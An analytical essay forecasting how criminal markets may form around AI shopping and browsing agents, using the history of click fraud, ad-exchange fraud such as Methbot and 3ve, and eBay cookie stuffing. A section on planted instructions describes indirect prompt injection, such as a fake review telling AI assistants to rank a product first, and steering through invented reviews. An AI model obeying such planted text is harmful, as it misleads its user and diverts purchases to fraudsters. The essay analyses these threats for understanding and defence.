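# Criminal markets around AI shopping and browsing agents: a forecast from the history of online advertising fraud

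## What shopping agents do and what counts as a criminal market

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, compares, recommends or buys products for a user. A browsing agent is an AI system that reads and operates websites for a user, whether or not it buys anything. The two overlap, and in 2026 Meta, OpenAI, Google and several smaller firms offered products that did some or all of this. An agent's choices can determine which shop gets an order and which website collects a referral fee, so anyone who can influence those choices can redirect the money. Online advertising has had a similar weakness since the late 1990s, when companies began to pay automatically for clicks and referrals and fraudsters began to fake them. The history of those frauds offers a way to estimate how soon manipulating agents might grow from a set of tricks into an organised trade.

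### One purchase from request to delivery

Take a user who wants a quiet cordless vacuum for a small apartment, an example from Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ShoppingComp*, a test of shopping assistants built at ByteDance. The user supplies the request, and nobody earns anything yet beyond a possible subscription fee for the agent. The request is a wish and not a specification, so the agent first has to turn it into limits it can check, such as noise, weight and storage size. (A rice cooker for a family of three or four, in the same authors' illustration, becomes a capacity of about three litres.)

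The agent then queries a search engine or a shop's catalogue. If it opens a sponsored result, the advertiser pays for the click. Next it reads the pages the results link to. Manufacturers write the specifications, sellers write the listings, magazines and bloggers write the comparisons, and customers, or people posing as customers, write the reviews. Almost none of these writers have any obligation to the user, and many earn money from the visit, through advertising on the page or a commission if the visitor buys.

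The agent then ranks the products, using the judgement of the company behind it. The candidates can include many poor matches even when nobody has tampered with them. For one question about gaming mice, Tou and colleagues collected 34 candidate products and found that only 3 met every requirement. The company's earnings at this stage depend on its business model. Meta plans to charge transaction fees and subscriptions for its agent Muse, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

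The agent must also choose a seller, since a dozen shops may stock the same vacuum. The shops supply prices, stock levels and delivery dates. If the chosen shop is hosted on a marketplace, the marketplace takes a fee, and whoever the shop has recorded as the referrer earns a commission.

The next step is payment. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total and approves them with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, and the charge goes to the user's real card (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). The seller receives the price minus bank and payment company fees. The seller also handles delivery and returns, and the user can't tell whether the listing was true until the box arrives.

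The user sees the beginning and end of this sequence but very little of the middle. Approving a purchase confirms that the user agreed to this vacuum at this price, but doesn't check the pages that put it at the top of the list. If the vacuum is mediocre, the user can't easily tell whether someone manipulated the agent, because agents make plenty of poor choices on their own. In autumn 2026, Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

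### Three forms of agent

The simplest shopping assistants search for products, compare them and give the user a list with links, but leave the buying to the user. ChatGPT works this way for most of its shoppers. OpenAI tried a purchase feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 it offered a redesigned product comparison instead, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Retailers' own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky and Home Depot's Magic Apron, do similar work for a single shop.

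Browser-operating agents go further by loading a shop's ordinary pages, filling the cart, completing the forms and paying, much as a person would. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, can browse, choose and check out, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). It keeps comparing products after the user closes the app, but Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, according to *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026). Yang's *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* opens with a venture capitalist who asked Instinct, a consumer agent from a smaller firm, only to look up hotels. Instinct offered to fill in a booking form on Booking.com.

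The remaining kind of agent pays through a checkout protocol, an agreed format that lets it check out directly with the shop's computers instead of working through the store's pages. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google's agent uses the Universal Commerce Protocol. Microsoft has Copilot Checkout, and Mastercard announced that it would bring its own agent payment service to it.

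Real products don't always fit neatly into these categories. Muse mostly operates stores' web pages, but Meta also agreed with Shopify to use the Shop Pay checkout on Shopify's stores, as Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*. ChatGPT Wallet is a payment method, not a shopping protocol. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment that businesses can accept with their existing systems. It was first offered to US Pro subscribers through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases within spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). If that happens, users could stop even glancing at each order.

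In the autumn, agent orders shifted quickly from protocols to stores' own pages. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's running count of the orders agents place with its client shops, shows that stores' pages took 15% of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November, when the other 20% went through a protocol. In that November week, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. One popular product seems to have reversed the ratio in eleven weeks, and another could reverse it again. For now, though, most agent buying runs through pages that carry free text written by many different people. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) noted that Amazon, the largest shop, blocks outside agents, so it has little part in this buying.

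### How much shopping passes through agents

Shopping agents buy very little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same days in 2025. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agent orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016%. Agent orders are larger on average ($218 against $98 for direct purchases, in Forter's data), so they would make up roughly 0.04% of spending, which is close to the Stripe estimate. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the share as "less than 1%", which is correct but far above both estimates.

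Growth rates make the same facts look much bigger. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify claimed 3.3 times the agent sales of the previous Black Friday, but *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that nobody had put a dollar figure on those sales. Cheq, a security company that verifies agents, saw agent traffic rise a hundredfold in 45 days, according to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026). All three firms sell to shops that worry about agents or hope to profit from them. The gap between 197 and 3.3 is so wide that the firms are most likely counting different things from different, tiny starting points.

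Visits referred by AI, in which a person clicks a link from an assistant and may then buy something, are a separate and larger quantity. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that such visits to US retail sites grew 91% in a year. Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025) reports yearly growth of 805% on Black Friday 2025. AI assistants still bring in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites. Adobe also found that a visit from an AI source brought in about twice the revenue of any other visit. Together, these figures cap AI-referred sales at around 2% of online revenue, or some $300 million on Cyber Monday. This is a rough ceiling from two firms' data, but it suggests that an attacker who can only influence recommendations may reach far more money than one who waits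 for agents to make purchases.

No count includes an agent's influence on a purchase if there was no click. A shopper may ask an agent to compare products, discover a shop that way and buy somewhere else. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reported that this is why retailers can't tie agent visits to sales.

Surveys and forecasts deserve less weight. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's shopping (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*), but someone who plans to ask a chatbot for gift ideas may not buy anything. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the week (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026, *Salesforce Data*). Adobe measured only $48.6 billion in all US online spending over the five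 days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Salesforce's figure is presumably worldwide, and "AI-driven" can include any sale in which AI played some part, so the figure doesn't show how much money an agent controls.

### Planted instructions and other steering

Indirect prompt injection is text planted in a page, review or listing that an AI agent reads and may follow as an instruction. Suppose the maker of a loud vacuum posts a customer review with a sentence telling AI assistants to rank that vacuum first. The agent collects the review along with two hundred others. Because a language model receives its user's request and the text of web pages as one stream of words, it may treat the planted sentence as part of its instructions.

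Steering is the broader term for changing which product or seller an agent picks, with or without planted instructions. The same manufacturer could instead pay for twenty invented blog reviews that praise how quiet the vacuum is. The reviews contain no instructions, but the agent finds them, counts them as evidence and recommends the vacuum. A careful human reader might do the same.

Much steering of agents is ordinary commerce. People who work in generative engine optimisation (GEO) write or plant web content so that AI assistants mention or recommend a product, and a seller who publishes accurate noise measurements for this purpose cheats nobody. Agents are less susceptible than people to advertisements designed for human eyes, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported, so honest sellers also have reason to work on the text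 that agents read. Steering becomes fraud when the content is false or when someone collects money under false pretences. This distinction will be hard to police because honest and dishonest sellers can hire the same writers.

### Three older payment rules

Criminals can profit from a manipulated choice only if they have a payout route, a way to turn a click, recommendation or purchase into money. Three such routes have long histories of abuse.

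In pay-per-click advertising, the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks on its advertisement. A vacuum maker, for example, might bid $2 per click to have its advertisement shown in searches for "cordless vacuum". Search companies also place advertisements on independent websites and share the click revenue with the owners. It is click fraud when a site owner earns money by clicking on the advertisements on their own site, or by having a program do it, and also when a rival clicks to use up the maker's budget.

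Affiliate commission is a share of a sale paid to whoever is recorded as having referred the buyer. A blogger joins a shop's programme and receives a link with a personal code. When a reader follows the link, the reader's browser stores the code in a small file called a cookie. If the reader buys within a set period, often a few weeks, the shop looks up the cookie and pays the blogger a percentage. The rule and record that determine who gets the credit are called attribution. Because the shop can see only the cookie and not the recommendation, someone who places a cookie without recommending anything can still collect the commission.

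An advertising exchange is an automated auction that sells advertising space one page view at a time. While a page loads, software acting for the website describes the page and the visitor, and advertisers' software bids in a fraction of a second. The highest bidder's advertisement appears, and the money passes through several intermediaries to whoever offered the space. Each payment is a fraction of a cent or a few cents, so income depends on volume. The buyer relies on being told truthfully which site the page belongs to and that the visitor is a person, because it can hardly check either in the time available.

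In each case, a new rule triggered automatic payment for a signal (a click, a cookie or a page view) that stood in for what the payer wanted, a person's interest. The signal cost almost nothing to fake. With shopping agents, the signal is the agent's choice, which stands in for a fair comparison and can be manipulated with cheap web text. The main difference is that a person still approves most purchases. The older payment rules also remain in use. By Adobe's measure, paid search accounted for 31.5% of US online retail revenue on Cyber Monday 2026, and affiliates and partners, including social media influencers, accounted for 25.1%. A manipulated agent can send traffic through these two channels, which together brought in more than half of that day's revenue.

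### When a fraud counts as industrialised

A criminal market exists when people buy and sell the parts of a fraud from one another, so that a newcomer needs cash more than skill. An attack counts as industrialised when its parts are on sale at posted prices, unrelated groups reuse the same tools, and investigators have shown that a single operation took more than $1 million. Posted prices distinguish a trade from favours among acquaintances. Reuse means that the method will survive its inventor's arrest. The $1 million threshold excludes stunts and demonstrations. Evidence that an operation passed it must come from court records or a comparably detailed investigation, because security companies have an interest in large estimates.

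To compare speeds across frauds, four milestones need dates:

1. the payment rule's launch at scale;
2. the first documented profitable abuse;
3. the first organised operation or service for sale;
4. the first single operation shown to have taken over $1 million.

These dates record only what became public. Successful fraudsters don't disclose what they do, so real abuse will usually have started earlier than its milestone, by an unknown margin.

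The $1 million threshold is hard to reach at present volumes. At an assumed commission of 5%, a fraudster would have needed credit for every agent order that Stripe recorded over the four days. A sham shop that kept the whole price would have needed about 4,600 orders of average size, or roughly one in twenty of those recorded.

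## Click fraud and bot-driven advertising fraud

### Two reasons to fake a click

Website owners fake clicks on the ads they host to earn income, and an advertiser's competitors fake clicks to drain its budget. *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A*, a Google study by Daswani and Stoppelman, notes that once the advertiser's daily budget is used up, a competitor can reach the remaining customers with less competition.

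Suppose the vacuum maker that pays $2 a click has a budget of $100 a day. Fifty false clicks exhaust it. If a competitor makes them, the vacuum maker's advertisements stop appearing for the rest of the day. A website owner who makes them earns about $70, because search companies typically keep 30% and pass on the rest (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014, *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*). The owner can also do this to any advertiser whose advertisements appear on the site, while the competitor benefits from exhausting only a few rivals' budgets. This probably explains why all the large operations described below worked from the website owner's side.

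### From hired clickers to infected computers

The earliest method was to click by hand. Google's *A new case study on botnet-based click fraud* (2007) mentions people who clicked on advertisements themselves and others who hired low-paid workers to do it all day. Some websites recruited members, told them what to click and paid them a tiny share of the proceeds. Nobody seems to have counted these clickers or added up their income, though a few cases reached court. In November 2004 Google sued Auctions Expert International, a member of its advertising programme, over false clicks on the firm's own site, and won $75,000 in 2005.

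Software then replaced the people hired to click. By 2007 anyone could buy a clicking program online, and Daswani and Stoppelman named four of them. But Google could recognise their clicks even when the programs sent them through other people's computers. A botnet, a collection of infected computers controlled by one operator, was harder to deal with because each machine belonged to a real person and needed to click only occasionally.

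Clickbot.A was an early botnet of this kind. In mid-May 2006 an incident handler at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found it running on about 100 computers, a number he could look up on the operator's control page because it had no password. A month later the security companies RSA and Panda Labs put the number at more than 100,000. Daswani and Stoppelman thought the operator had probably paid or bartered with the owner of an existing botnet to install the program, so a trade in infected machines already existed.

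The operator also needed somebody to pay for the clicks. He or she set up sham search engines and applied to show advertisements supplied by small, real search engines, which in turn got them from larger companies such as Google. The advertiser would pay Google, Google would pay the small search engine, and the small search engine would pay the operator. Daswani and Stoppelman estimated the most that this could have cost Google's advertisers:

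100,000 machines × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000

Here 0.1 is the chance that a click led to a page with Google advertisements, 0.5 is the chance that the program then clicked on one of them, and $0.50 is the price of a click. The true chance and price were both lower. Google also marked the clicks as invalid, so the operator may have earned nothing from them. But the estimate leaves out other search companies and the pornography sites that paid the operator for visitors. It also comes from Google employees, whose company had an interest in a low figure and kept the exact figure secret. Clickbot.A looks like a trial run, since its version numbers began with 0.00 and some of its functions were unfinished.

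DNSChanger was a full-scale advertising fraud that ran from 2007 to October 2011. Vladimir Tsastsin, an Estonian, and six associates owned companies that posed as networks of websites. Advertising brokers paid these companies for each click or each advertisement displayed. The group's malicious software changed the setting that determines where a computer looks up web addresses, letting the group redirect its victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Estonian Cybercriminal Sentenced For Infecting 4 Million Computers In 100 Countries* gives two examples. A user who clicked on the search result for Apple's iTunes landed on the site of an unrelated business that claimed to sell Apple software. A user who opened the *Wall Street Journal*'s home page saw an advertisement for "Fashion Girl LA" in place of one for American Express.

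The diverted iTunes user was a real person who wanted something, and the fraud sent that person to the wrong seller. This is the older click fraud most similar to steering a shopping agent.

The FBI ended the scheme in November 2011 with Operation Ghost Click. Dark Reading's *FBI Busts $14 Million Botnet Fraud Gang* reports that agents raided data centres in New York and Chicago and disabled a control system of about 100 servers. As many as four million infected computers had contacted these servers, at least 500,000 of them in the United States. US prosecutors put the group's income at more than $14 million, which is about $3.50 per computer over nearly five years.

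Even this figure is open to dispute. Cluley's *Over 4 million infected PCs in 100 countries* reports that Estonian prosecutors claimed the group had earned $24.2 million, but the court found its guilt not proven. Tsastsin did plead guilty in New York in July 2015, and the judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $2.5 million.

### Measuring ZeroAccess

In 2010, the operators of the ZeroAccess botnet were using some 250,000 infected computers to frighten people into paying for fake antivirus software. In 2011, they switched to click fraud and Bitcoin mining. The security company Symantec estimated that the botnet included 1.9 million computers by August 2013.

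One ZeroAccess program opened web pages in a hidden window and clicked on advertisements without the user's involvement. Another, which Pearce and colleagues called Serpent, waited until the user clicked on a search result and then sent the user to an advertiser's site instead. Serpent's visitors were human and occasionally bought something, but traffic sellers who relied on ZeroAccess still had as little as a third of the usual rate of sales, so the advertising network automatically paid them less per click.

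Pearce and colleagues measured the fraud by studying what happened when Microsoft tried to shut down the servers that sent out the clicking instructions in December 2013. In the click records of a large advertising network, they looked for traffic sellers whose clicks collapsed within the hour and rose again when the operators distributed a new program. They checked about 2,000 suspicious accounts by hand and were confident about 54, which alone produced more than 100,000 clicks a day.

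The estimate for the whole botnet, extrapolated from 54 accounts, was much less certain. The researchers doubled the click count to allow for accounts on the same network that were too small or too mixed to classify. They then multiplied it by five, because only 367 of the 1,766 false clicks they had traced passed through that network. This gave about one million clicks a day. The network said such clicks cost advertisers 10 to 30 cents each. At 10 cents, advertisers would lose $100,000 a day, and at 30 cents, $300,000. The researchers called their figure a best guess and suggested it might be right to within a factor of ten.

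They also couldn't say how much of the money reached the operators. It passed through a series of resellers between the advertiser and the fraudster, in one case 13 web domains long, and each took a cut. The resellers had little reason to look closely at traffic they were paid to pass on. Before the resellers' share, $100,000 a day spread over 1.9 million machines is about five cents each, so the business made sense only because infected computers were so cheap.

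### What advertising exchanges changed

Ad exchanges let fraudsters earn money without clicks, just by making a page load. In 2016, video ads on well-known sites sold for about $13 per thousand views, or 1.3 cents each. Eight views brought in as much as one of ZeroAccess's cheaper clicks, and nobody expected the viewer to do anything afterwards.

Exchanges also let operators lie about which website they were selling advertising space on. In search advertising, an operator could not pass off a worthless website as a valuable one. An offer on an exchange may pass through several auctions before anyone buys it, and the buyer can hardly check the address. An operator could therefore load a blank page, call it a page of the *New York Times* and charge accordingly. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and the ad fraud detection company White Ops (now HUMAN), describes how fraudsters forged both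 human audiences and the advertising space of prestigious publishers. They used software for both, so they could produce billions of forgeries.

### How Methbot worked

Methbot is the best documented of these operations because its organiser went to trial. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian living in Bulgaria, ran Media Methane, a company that presented itself as an advertising network. Other networks contracted with it as they would with an ordinary intermediary, paying it to place advertisements, mostly videos, on websites, but it had no websites to place them on.

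Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres in Dallas and Amsterdam instead of infecting computers. His programmers wrote software that loaded real advertisements on blank pages and falsely reported that the pages belonged to about 6,000 publishers, from the *New York Times* to the *Staten Island Advance*. Other software imitated human visitors by simulating mouse movements, stopping videos halfway and appearing to be logged in to Facebook.

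Thousands of visitors from one data centre would have looked suspicious, so Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of companies that supply home connections. To an advertising buyer, a server in Dallas then looked like a home computer. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that White Ops valued the addresses alone at about $4 million, a large investment for a fraud that earlier groups had run on hijacked computers. But antivirus companies kept finding and cleaning hijacked computers, a problem that rented servers avoided.

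Media Methane then billed the other networks for the views. Zhukov moved the money through accounts in six countries, including Latvia, Cyprus and the United Kingdom, and kept 75% of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars* lists the *New York Times*, Comcast, Nestle Purina and a children's hospital in Texas among the victims. At a three-week trial in Brooklyn, prosecutors showed that Zhukov had called himself the "king of fraud", and the jury convicted him in May 2021.

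### How 3ve worked

Google and White Ops came across 3ve (pronounced "Eve") while assessing Methbot. At first 3ve looked like a small, ordinary botnet, but it grew quickly in 2017. The investigators eventually identified three parts, which obtained their machines and addresses in different ways.

One part ran its false visitors in data centres, as Methbot had, but made them appear to come from infected home computers and from blocks of addresses that the operators had taken over from companies. Another used up to 700,000 home computers at a time, all infected with a program called Kovter. A control server directed each computer to a fake page, which opened in a browser hidden from the computer's owner. The page requested an advertisement, the request went to auction, and the winning advertiser paid for an advertisement that no person saw. The remaining part used only data centres, so buyers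 could spot it more easily, but it could process far more traffic.

The operators of 3ve sold this supply through more than 60,000 seller accounts and imitated more than 10,000 websites. When buyers blocked one part of the operation, the others continued. The operators also seem to have supplied other people's frauds by selling some of their false visitors to website owners who wanted a bigger audience.

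Prosecutors unsealed charges over both operations in November 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, three men ran the Kovter part of 3ve behind a sham advertising network from December 2015 to October 2018. They allegedly used more than 1.7 million infected computers and caused businesses to pay more than $29 million. That is about $17 per computer, well above DNSChanger's $3.50, but the DNSChanger figure counts what the criminals collected rather than what businesses paid.

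### $3 million a day or $7 million in total

White Ops revealed Methbot in December 2016 and said the operation was taking between $3 million and $5 million a day. AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* extended this to more than $1 billion a year. Five years later, at Zhukov's sentencing, prosecutors put the total for the whole operation, from September 2014 to December 2016, at just over $7 million, which Methbot would have earned in two or three days at the rate White Ops had published.

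White Ops estimated Methbot's revenue by multiplying the number of views it could offer by an average price, without having seen any payments. MarTech's *White Ops reports biggest ad fraud botnet found yet* gives the inputs as 200 to 300 million views a day and $13.04 per thousand. These produce $2.6 million to $3.9 million a day, and the upper end of the published range would need nearly 400 million daily views. The calculation assumes that advertisers bought nearly all of these views at full price, but buyers may have ignored many of the offers and filters may have caught others.

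Timing explains part of the gap. Methbot was small when White Ops found it in September 2015 and expanded sharply only in October 2016, so a daily figure from its peak should exceed the average. But even if the entire $7 million came in between the start of October and the day of the report, that would be less than $90,000 a day, and the estimate would still be at least 34 times too high.

The court's figure is low because prosecutors count only what they can prove, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* refers only to losses in the American advertising industry. Advertisers may also have paid more than Media Methane received, since other intermediaries took their share first. But these omissions seem unlikely to add up to a factor of 34. Zhukov's own income was a little over $4.8 million, which at a 75% share implies proceeds of about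 $6.4 million, close to what the victims paid. The true total was probably higher than $7 million, but much closer to that than to $1 billion.

White Ops may also have overestimated Methbot's costs. The company thought the operators were spending more than $200,000 a month, which would be more than $5.4 million over the operation's 27 months. That doesn't fit with an income of $7 million, of which Zhukov kept $4.8 million, so either the heavy spending began late or the estimate was too high.

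By 2018 White Ops had become more careful. It and Google estimated that 3ve sent out between 3 billion and 12 billion bid requests (offers of one advertising space at auction) a day at its peak, but they warned that more requests didn't necessarily mean higher charges to advertisers. The warning was justified, because at Methbot's $13 per thousand, even 3 billion requests would have been worth $39 million a day, more than prosecutors alleged for the main part of 3ve in almost three years.

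Not every company's estimate is this far off. For ZeroAccess, the security company Sophos estimated up to $2.7 million a month, or $90,000 a day, which agrees well with the $100,000 a day that Pearce and colleagues estimated by a different method. MarTech printed $900,000 a day for the same botnet. An outsider who saw only one of these numbers couldn't have told whether it was accurate. Any income figure based on traffic is therefore best read as an upper limit until someone finds the payments, and that limit could be ten or even fifty times the real income. Publications also keep repeating the large figures after they have been corrected. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* repeated the estimate of $3 million to $5 million a day alongside the court's total of $7 million.

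### Phones and televisions

After the arrests of 2018, the fraud moved to cheaper devices. In March 2025 HUMAN described BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than a million Android devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Some carried malware when they left the factory or warehouse, and others picked it up from apps their owners installed. Several groups shared the infected devices, using them to load hidden advertisements, click on others and rent out the owners' internet connections. When Google sued the unidentified operators in New York in July 2025, it said the botnet included more than 10 million devices.

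SlopAds, which HUMAN disclosed in September 2025, ran on phones through 224 apps in Google's app store, which users had downloaded more than 38 million times. Some of the apps opened hidden pages on the operators' own game and news sites and generated false views and clicks there. HUMAN counted up to 2.3 billion bid requests a day from the scheme, somewhat fewer than the lowest estimate for 3ve. Google removed the apps.

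Neither count is good evidence of income. Downloads include phones on which the fraud never ran, and a bid request can be worth very little, as the 3ve case shows. The two operations are better evidence that this kind of fraud has persisted. About twenty years after Clickbot.A, criminals were still assembling millions of machines to imitate interested people, which they presumably wouldn't do at a loss. With BADBOX 2.0, they could also spread the cost by using the same television box for advertising fraud and for a customer who wanted to use someone else's home internet connection.

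### The four milestones

For search clicks, the starting date is 1998 if we count from when advertisers first paid by the click, on the search engine GoTo.com. It is 2003 if we count from when payments to ordinary websites became common, with Google's launch of AdSense, a programme open to almost any site owner. The Auctions Expert lawsuit documents abuse by November 2004. Clickbot.A was an organised operation by May 2006, and clicking programs were on sale by April 2007.

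DNSChanger is the earliest of these operations with more than $1 million of income documented in court records. Its $14 million came from both diverted clicks and replaced advertisements, but clicks needed to make up only 7% of that to bring in $1 million. If the money came in evenly, the group earned its first million within five months. Income more likely started slowly, which would put the first million around 2008.

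Ad exchanges existed by 2005, but auctions of single page views spread after Google opened its exchange to them in September 2009. In 2013 the security firm spider.io described Chameleon, a botnet that faked views on about 200 websites. The firm estimated the losses at $6 million a month. The Methbot case gives reason to distrust estimates of this kind, though the abuse was real. Court records begin with Methbot in September 2014. Because Methbot grew late, it probably passed $1 million in 2016, and it had certainly done so by December of that year.

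| Milestone | False clicks on search advertisements | Exchange fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment rule launched at scale | 1998 (2003 for payments to ordinary websites) | 2009 |
| 2. First documented profitable abuse | 2004 | 2013 |
| 3. First organised operation or service for sale | 2006 | 2014 |
| 4. First operation shown to have taken over $1 million | about 2008, by 2011 at the latest | probably 2016 |
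| Charges that made milestone 4 public | November 2011 | November 2018 |

Exchange fraud took about seven years to go from the payment rule to the first million. Click fraud took about ten years from 1998, but only five from 2003, when strangers could easily sign up to be paid. The later date seems the better comparison for a criminal market, because a fraudster needs a way to collect the money as well as an advertiser who pays. Measured from 2003, click fraud took no longer than exchange fraud.

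Charges came about three years after DNSChanger made its first $1 million and about two years after Methbot did. If somebody earned $1 million by steering shopping agents in 2026, the proof might not appear in a court record until 2028 or 2029.

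## Cookie stuffing in affiliate marketing

One advertising network automatically paid less for ZeroAccess's clicks because the visitors bought so little. Cookie stuffing instead claims credit for real purchases. The fraudster places a referral record on many people's browsers without their knowledge, then waits for some of them to buy things they were going to buy anyway. This works even though affiliate programmes pay nothing until somebody buys, a condition that led some analysts to call them "fraud-proof", according to Edelman's *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index* (2025), a collection of court cases.

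### The last-click rule

When several websites have influenced one purchase, shops usually use last-click attribution to decide which to pay. The affiliate whose cookie reached the browser most recently gets the credit, according to 24metrics, a company that sells affiliate-tracking tools. The period in which a cookie counts is called the referral window.

Suppose a shop sells a cordless vacuum for $250 and pays affiliates 5% on purchases made within 30 days of a shopper following their link. A shopper reads a blogger's review on 1 March, follows the link to the shop, and returns on 11 March to buy the vacuum. The shop finds the blogger's cookie and pays the blogger $12.50. If the shopper had also followed a link from a price-comparison site on 8 March, that site would have received the whole $12.50, even if the review was the main reason for the purchase. If the shopper had waited until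 mid-April, no affiliate would have earned a commission.

Suppose that on 10 March the shopper opens a forum page that contains a fraudster's code. The code makes the browser contact the shop in the background, as though the shopper had clicked a link, and the shop's site stores a cookie with the fraudster's ID. The shopper buys the vacuum the next day as planned, and the fraudster gets the $12.50 instead of the blogger. If there had been no blogger, the shop would have lost the money by paying commission on a sale it was going to make anyway.

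Most people who receive such a cookie won't buy from that shop within the window, so the fraudster needs a lot of them. If a million browsers receive the cookie and 1% of their owners spend $50 at the shop in the next 30 days, the commission is:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × $50 × 0.05 = $25,000

These inputs are invented, but they show why a very popular shop is the best target. The more people already shop there, the more likely a cookie placed on a random person's browser is to earn a commission.

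The shop's own records would show that it paid an affiliate $25,000 for bringing in $500,000 of sales. The customers are real and their cards work. To notice the loss, the shop would have to know what these customers would have spent without the affiliate, which sales records don't show. The more sales a fraudulent affiliate takes credit for, the better it looks to the shop. Edelman and Brandi (2015) describe merchants who oversee thousands of affiliates they have never met. Such merchants have little besides sales figures to judge affiliates by.

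### eBay's two biggest affiliates

eBay paid affiliates when someone they had referred signed up, or bought or sold an item, within a set period, as Out-Law's *EBay sues business partners over alleged cookie stuffing* explains. Commission Junction, an affiliate network, tracked the referrals and made the payments. The top earner was Shawn Hogan of Digital Point Solutions, and the second was Brian Dunning, who owned a company called Kessler's Flying Circus with his brother Todd.

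Dunning's guilty plea gives the clearest account of the method. He wrote two free applications that people could add to their web pages. One showed the location of visitors to a MySpace profile, and the other showed which sites linked to a blog. When anyone opened a page that used either application, their browser received an eBay cookie with the Dunnings' ID, although they had not clicked on an eBay advertisement or seen anything from eBay (the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*). The page owners spread the fraud without knowing about the cookies. Hogan's indictment describes a similar scheme, in which "a large number of web pages" falsely reported referrals to eBay.

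According to the indictments, Hogan received more than $15.5 million from eBay between January 2006 and June 2007, and Dunning received more than $5.3 million. MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud* gives a total of $28 million for Hogan, citing court documents. These sums cover all of the two men's commissions, including any they earned honestly. Hogan said that his advertising network also displayed tens of millions of ordinary eBay advertisements a day.

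In Dunning's case, the two sides agreed for sentencing purposes that $200,000 to $400,000 of some $5.2 million, or 4% to 8%, came from the fraud. This negotiated figure may be too low. Dunning told the FBI that his eBay income had grown a great deal once the applications began to spread, and eBay claimed to have lost millions to his company. But nobody proved the larger amount, and accounts that treat the full $20 million or more as stolen go well beyond the evidence.

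### How eBay found the fraud

In 2005 an employee of Commission Junction asked Hogan about possible cookie stuffing, and he blamed a coding error. Later Todd Dunning reported Hogan to eBay. His brother Brian thought Todd was jealous of Hogan's higher income and made him call back several months later to retract the report, according to an FBI interview attached to *United States' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Suppress Evidence* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2013).

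eBay investigated in June 2007. eBay (2009) told the court that its analysts had measured the time between each cookie's arrival and the purchase or registration that followed. They then compared the results for the two suspected schemes with those for users whom affiliates had legitimately referred. The comparison presumably worked because somebody who clicks on an advertisement often wants to buy something at that moment, while somebody with a stuffed cookie buys whenever they next happen to need something. The defendants argued that eBay had held data showing the fraud since April 2004. eBay replied that the data meant nothing until it knew what to look for, which seems fair, since every sale looked normal on its own.

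The date of the discovery is more doubtful. eBay said it had no reason to suspect fraud before June 2007, but it had an interest in saying so because the legal time limits for its claims ran from the discovery. Dunning told the FBI that Hogan had once passed on a warning from a contact inside eBay that the company had detected Dunning's cookie stuffing. Dunning said he then changed his technique, and according to his plea agreement, the scheme with the two applications began in about May 2006. If he was telling the truth, somebody at eBay probably knew about his cookie stuffing at least a year before the official discovery.

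The two men also paid employees of the companies that were supposed to supervise them. Dunning said that for several months he gave 10% of his eBay income to a Commission Junction employee who had previously worked for him, in return for inside information. Hogan wrote that he gave an eBay employee $50,000 to buy a car.

The FBI searched Dunning's home on 18 June 2007. He told the agents that eBay had a "stupid program", because the average person regularly visits eBay and buys things with or without affiliates. He offered this as a defence, but it also explains why he hadn't earned the commissions.

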